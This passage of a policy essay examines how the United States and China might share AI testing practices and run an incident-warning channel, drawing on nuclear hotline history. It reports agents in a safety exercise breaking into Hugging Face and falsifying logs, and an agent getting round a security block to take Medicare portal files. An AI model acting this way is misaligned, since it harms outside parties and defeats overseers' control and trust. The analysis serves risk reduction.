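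By then a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 it began investigating the weapons laboratories too. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen secrets of advanced American weapons. The New York Times reported in March 1999 that a Los Alamos scientist was under suspicion, and two days later the government announced that it had fired him.

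Prosecutors later charged Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American, with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but did not accuse him of passing them to China. They had him held in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. The scandal ended the exchanges between the weapons laboratories.

The informant's evidence dated from 1995, so it cannot have come from the joint projects, which began two years later. Earlier visits are harder to rule out by date alone. But the exchanges became politically impossible whether or not anything had leaked through them, and the work on guarding nuclear material ended along with the more sensitive contacts.

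Civilian work fared better. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese safeguards specialists, several of whom later created China's system for accounting for nuclear material. Their institute had done no weapons research since 1970, so visitors could learn fewer unrelated secrets there. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes another programme, which Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 and which included work on protection against nuclear terrorism. The two governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since ended official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, though experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

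### What an exchange of testing practices could contain

Bessent's November plan to share best practices for testing models could involve two of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated. Discussing when to test a model and how to report the result would be work on protocols, while discussing how to elicit the model's most dangerous abilities would be work on evaluations and would be riskier. The governments could divide the material into these two categories.

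| Part of testing | Could share | Should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | When tests take place, how many questions testers ask, who reviews the results | Security arrangements at the laboratory |
| Questions | Topics and harmless examples | Dangerous questions and their answers |
| Technique | How much time and computing power testers used | New ways of drawing out a model's abilities |
| Results | Scores on models already published | Scores on unreleased models |
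| Failures | General types, after repair | Working jailbreaks |

The United States and China could start by testing the same open-weight model in their own laboratories, so that neither had to show the other anything secret. Suppose the model solved 62% of a set of harmless problems in the American tests and 48% in the Chinese tests. Different scoring rules might explain the gap, and the two sides could discuss those freely. If the Americans had prompted the model better, their method might itself be valuable, and they could decline to share it. Testing in both languages would also be useful, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Chinese.

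MacCarthy and Schonander would include cyber attacks among the first subjects for discussion, along with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and dangerous errors in critical systems. Cyber attacks may be the hardest of these to discuss. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a secret test of models' cyber abilities, because publishing the thresholds could reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be an easier place to start, since neither country wants others to acquire such weapons. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains questions and correct answers that could help a terrorist, so the governments would have to share only topics, procedures and pass marks.

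Civilian testers would be better suited to the first meetings than the National Security Agency, which has expertise but also holds many secrets unrelated to the exchange. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than any other government body, but it cannot control their release. China has no clearly empowered body for the task, according to Asia Society. The American center could begin by sharing reports it has already published, although officials reportedly told it in June to pause new ones.

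Both governments should first agree on a list of subjects, then keep a record of everything they hand over. If someone later claimed that the exchange had leaked a method, investigators could check the list and the record for it. The governments might also be able to drop one subject and continue with the others.

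## How a channel for warning of AI incidents would work

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September would deal with AI accidents that testing does not prevent. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). But in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement named the staff or explained what would follow an alert. Both could be right, since two offices can have a working line before their governments agree on what to send over it.

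### Two incidents of 2026

Both incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks online by themselves. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

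The other incident happened in June, when an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data. After a security system blocked it, the agent found another way into a Medicare data portal at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Australia learned of this months later. CCTV News (央视新闻) reports that OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September.

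### From the developer to its government

Nobody can send a warning until somebody notices the incident, and the developer may not be the first to notice. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out. In October, researchers with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026).

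For the channel to work, a developer that learns of an incident has to tell its government. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. American rules so far come mainly from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office can pass reports to Washington but does not have to. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count in some circumstances. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

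China's rules for cybersecurity are faster. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report the more serious incidents, and most other operators four. But these rules cover operators whose own networks are harmed, so they fit badly when a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's network abroad. In a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi called in 2026 for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, so a wider reporting duty may follow. Companies will not welcome it. Kyle Chan told the news agency AFP, in a report published by Khaleej Times, that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already a weak point for them abroad.

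If each deadline ran from the day OpenAI recognised its agents, a 72-hour rule would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack by 23 July and a 15-day rule by 4 August. The attack ended on 13 July, so neither report could have helped stop it, only explained who was responsible. The channel should therefore also let a victim ask questions. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could have asked Washington about the attack on 16 July, and American officials could have asked American developers to check.

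### Judging an incident against a threshold

Officials then have to decide whether to tell the other country. They can't pass on every incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 306 incidents of AI systems acting out of control in July, according to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). If one in a hundred met the threshold for notification, the channel would carry about three notices a month.

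Stanciuc reported that Bessent proposed in September that the countries notify each other of incidents serious enough to be national security events. The agreement that followed did not define an incident, and 虎嗅网 notes that the two sides have not settled who decides what is serious. If each government judges its own incidents, it can avoid embarrassment by deciding that nothing serious happened. The other government can't be relied on to judge them instead, because it may not know about them.

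Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested three ways of sorting incidents. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

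| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| National security event (Bessent) | Depends on Washington's judgment | Depends on Washington's judgment |
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Notice due | No notice, because Australia is a third country |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| Research accident or deliberate attack (Sisson) | Accident, but no level set for notice | Accident, but no level set for notice |

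Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply quickly, since engineers can often establish that an agent entered a system long before they know what damage it did, but it would also catch many trivial cases. Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices, but the warning might arrive after a hospital had closed. Sisson's categories matter because a government responds differently to an accident than to an attack, but officials may not know the cause at first. Between 16 and 20 July, the Hugging Face break-in could have belonged to either category. A workable rule might use Triolo's trigger for government systems, hospitals and other essential services, and Chan's for everything else.

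Australia would not have received a warning under any of these triggers, because it is not a party to the channel. China and Australia agreed in November to hold their own AI dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*, but the agent in this case was American. China would also have had an interest in the news, since an agent that could get around an Australian security system might get around a Chinese one.

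A third incident fits the proposals even less well. In the spring an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding when a senior analyst recognised the mistake. CNN revealed this on 18 September, and 虎嗅网 suggests that it led to the agreement on a channel eight days later. The timing is weak evidence, since officials had discussed an emergency channel before the May summit. A wrongful boarding could have caused a more dangerous crisis than either OpenAI incident, even though no model had escaped and nobody had attacked a computer. A definition that covered such cases would have to include military decisions based on mistaken AI output.

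### Liu Chong's case for levels

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants China and the United States to begin with shared terms. Choi relays his argument from the South China Morning Post in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu thinks AI changes too fast to fix a clear line between safe and dangerous, so he proposes a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, instead of abstract red lines. The two countries would need common answers to questions such as when a model's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. They would not need to share technology or model weights, or adopt the same industrial policy.

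Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who favours early cooperation on nonstate actors, argues for the opposite approach to military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, she calls on the two countries to define and recognise each other's security red lines, though she also supports Sisson's idea of starting with a hierarchy of risks.

Liu's levels suit the response better than they suit the decision to send a notice. A simple scale could work like this:

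| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves a test but reaches no outside system | The developer tells its own government |
| 2 | An agent enters a foreign company's system | A notice within a day |
| 3 | An agent disrupts a hospital or bank abroad | An immediate notice and constant contact between experts |
| 4 | An agent reaches nuclear command systems | An immediate call between leaders |

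This scale is an illustration, not Liu's own. The boundary between its first two levels still works as a red line, because the duty to notify begins there. If officials could move that boundary during an incident, they could always find a reason not to notify. The governments could instead revise it once a year, which would meet Liu's objection that technology changes quickly.

Liu asks when developers must stop training, but Washington probably won't use the channel to settle that question, because an agreement would amount to a limit on development. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their models are closed. This argument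 has some merit, but openly published weights do not reveal what went wrong inside a Chinese laboratory either.

### Sending the notice and getting a reply

If American officials warned China about an AI agent in a Chinese hospital's network, someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and understand it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies, while Sisson wants leaders involved quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. These ideas are compatible because engineers could handle most notices and pass the rare grave ones upwards. For now the officials in charge are Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks. They were due to lead another round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in 聯合新聞網. China had not clearly named a body to receive such warnings when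 虎嗅網 wrote about the channel in September.

Written messages are safer than calls, since interpreters make mistakes and AI can now imitate voices. To show that a message is genuine, each government could keep a secret digital key and hand the other a matching public key in person. The sender would sign the message with its secret key, and the receiver would check the signature with the public key. The check would fail if anyone had changed a word after signing. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone holding the sender's secret key, but not that the message is true.

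Christopher LaRoche raised this difficulty in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Straits Times quotes him as writing that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The notice could list the agent's network addresses and the time the developer would shut it down. Chinese engineers could then check the addresses against their own records and see whether the traffic stopped. This would be useful evidence, but a deliberate attacker could provide the same evidence and call the attack an accident.

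An early notice is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal an intrusion that its victim had not found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials think 30% of such intrusions are deliberate, and that a government sends a notice before discovery in 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. After an early notice, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 3%. If Chinese engineers find the agent first, it rises to about 50%. This is why a delay of months, as in the Australian case, could do much more harm between rivals than between allies.

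A first notice about the Hugging Face attack, sent on 20 July, might have said that an American developer's agents had probably broken into the platform between 11 and 13 July, that nobody had ordered them to, and that the developer was containing them. It could also have listed the addresses the agents used and given a time for the next report. It would not have needed to explain how the model worked or how the agents got out. A notice about the Medicare portal could have been equally short, but it should have mentioned the attempt to write to the server, since an intruder who can alter medical data is more dangerous than one who can only read it.

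The receiving country should first reply with a bare acknowledgement, which a duty officer can send without asking a minister. Washington is 13 hours behind Beijing in winter, so a warning sent from Washington at 3 p.m. arrives in Beijing at 4 a.m. Li Yan, who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute within Liu's think tank, proposes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and hold rehearsals for extreme risks. Such rehearsals would show whether anyone answers a warning that arrives at night.

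### The record of hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working that August. The link, popularly called the "red telephone", was an encrypted teleprinter. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet Union that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. The message served the purpose LaRoche has in mind, and Soviet forces could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

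In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in more detail on when to send a warning. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before certain missile launches towards the other country. The agreement did not provide for inspectors. A similar list of events would suit an AI agreement better than a general reference to national security, although dangerous behaviour by a model is harder to define than an explosion.

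The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, made such notices routine. Their staff are on duty day and night and have handled most of the messages required by arms treaties. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for dangerous cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but denied responsibility, as it could have done if the warning had come through any other channel.

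The record between the United States and China is worse. President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's calls for days after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, although the two countries had agreed on a leaders' hotline the year before. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The countries agreed on a line between their defence ministries in 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The lines themselves worked. Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to decide on a position, or they may have stayed silent to show anger.

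Planned notices have sometimes worked better. China told the United States before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. ABC News reported that the two governments agreed at their September 2026 summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. This record suggests that, for AI, an office that exchanges small notices every month would work better than a telephone reserved for crises.

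### Why a channel needs little verification

A government has less temptation to cheat on a promise to send notices than on a limit on its models. The limit constrains it every day, while a notice is needed only after an incident, when the government often has its own reason to send one. If it would lose 10 by being mistaken for an attacker and 3 from the embarrassment of a notice, it should send one whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 30%. The victim can also check much of the notice's contents. Verification matters more for accidents that stay inside a laboratory, because the other government may never find out about them.

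A warning channel also depends less on which country is ahead than a limit would. Neither country has to give up a model or compensate the other for its restraint, and both benefit if an accident does not start a conflict. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A warning channel is one of the few arrangements that fit this aim and still offer China something useful.

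The gap in capability would still cause some friction. Most of the known incidents have come from American laboratories, so the United States would probably send more notices at first and reveal more about its models. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If China sent no notices for a long time, it might be because its models had caused no incidents, because its companies had not noticed any, or because they were hiding them.

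The channel can do much less about nonstate actors. If a gang runs a published model on its own server, the developer has no record of what the gang does, so the developer's government has nothing to report. A government that supplied a model to a proxy would have a strong reason not to report it. The channel could carry reports of stolen weights, but only if the governments counted theft as an incident. If a gang attacked an American hospital from China, Washington could use the channel to send evidence and ask for help, but the channel would not oblige China to cut off the gang's servers.
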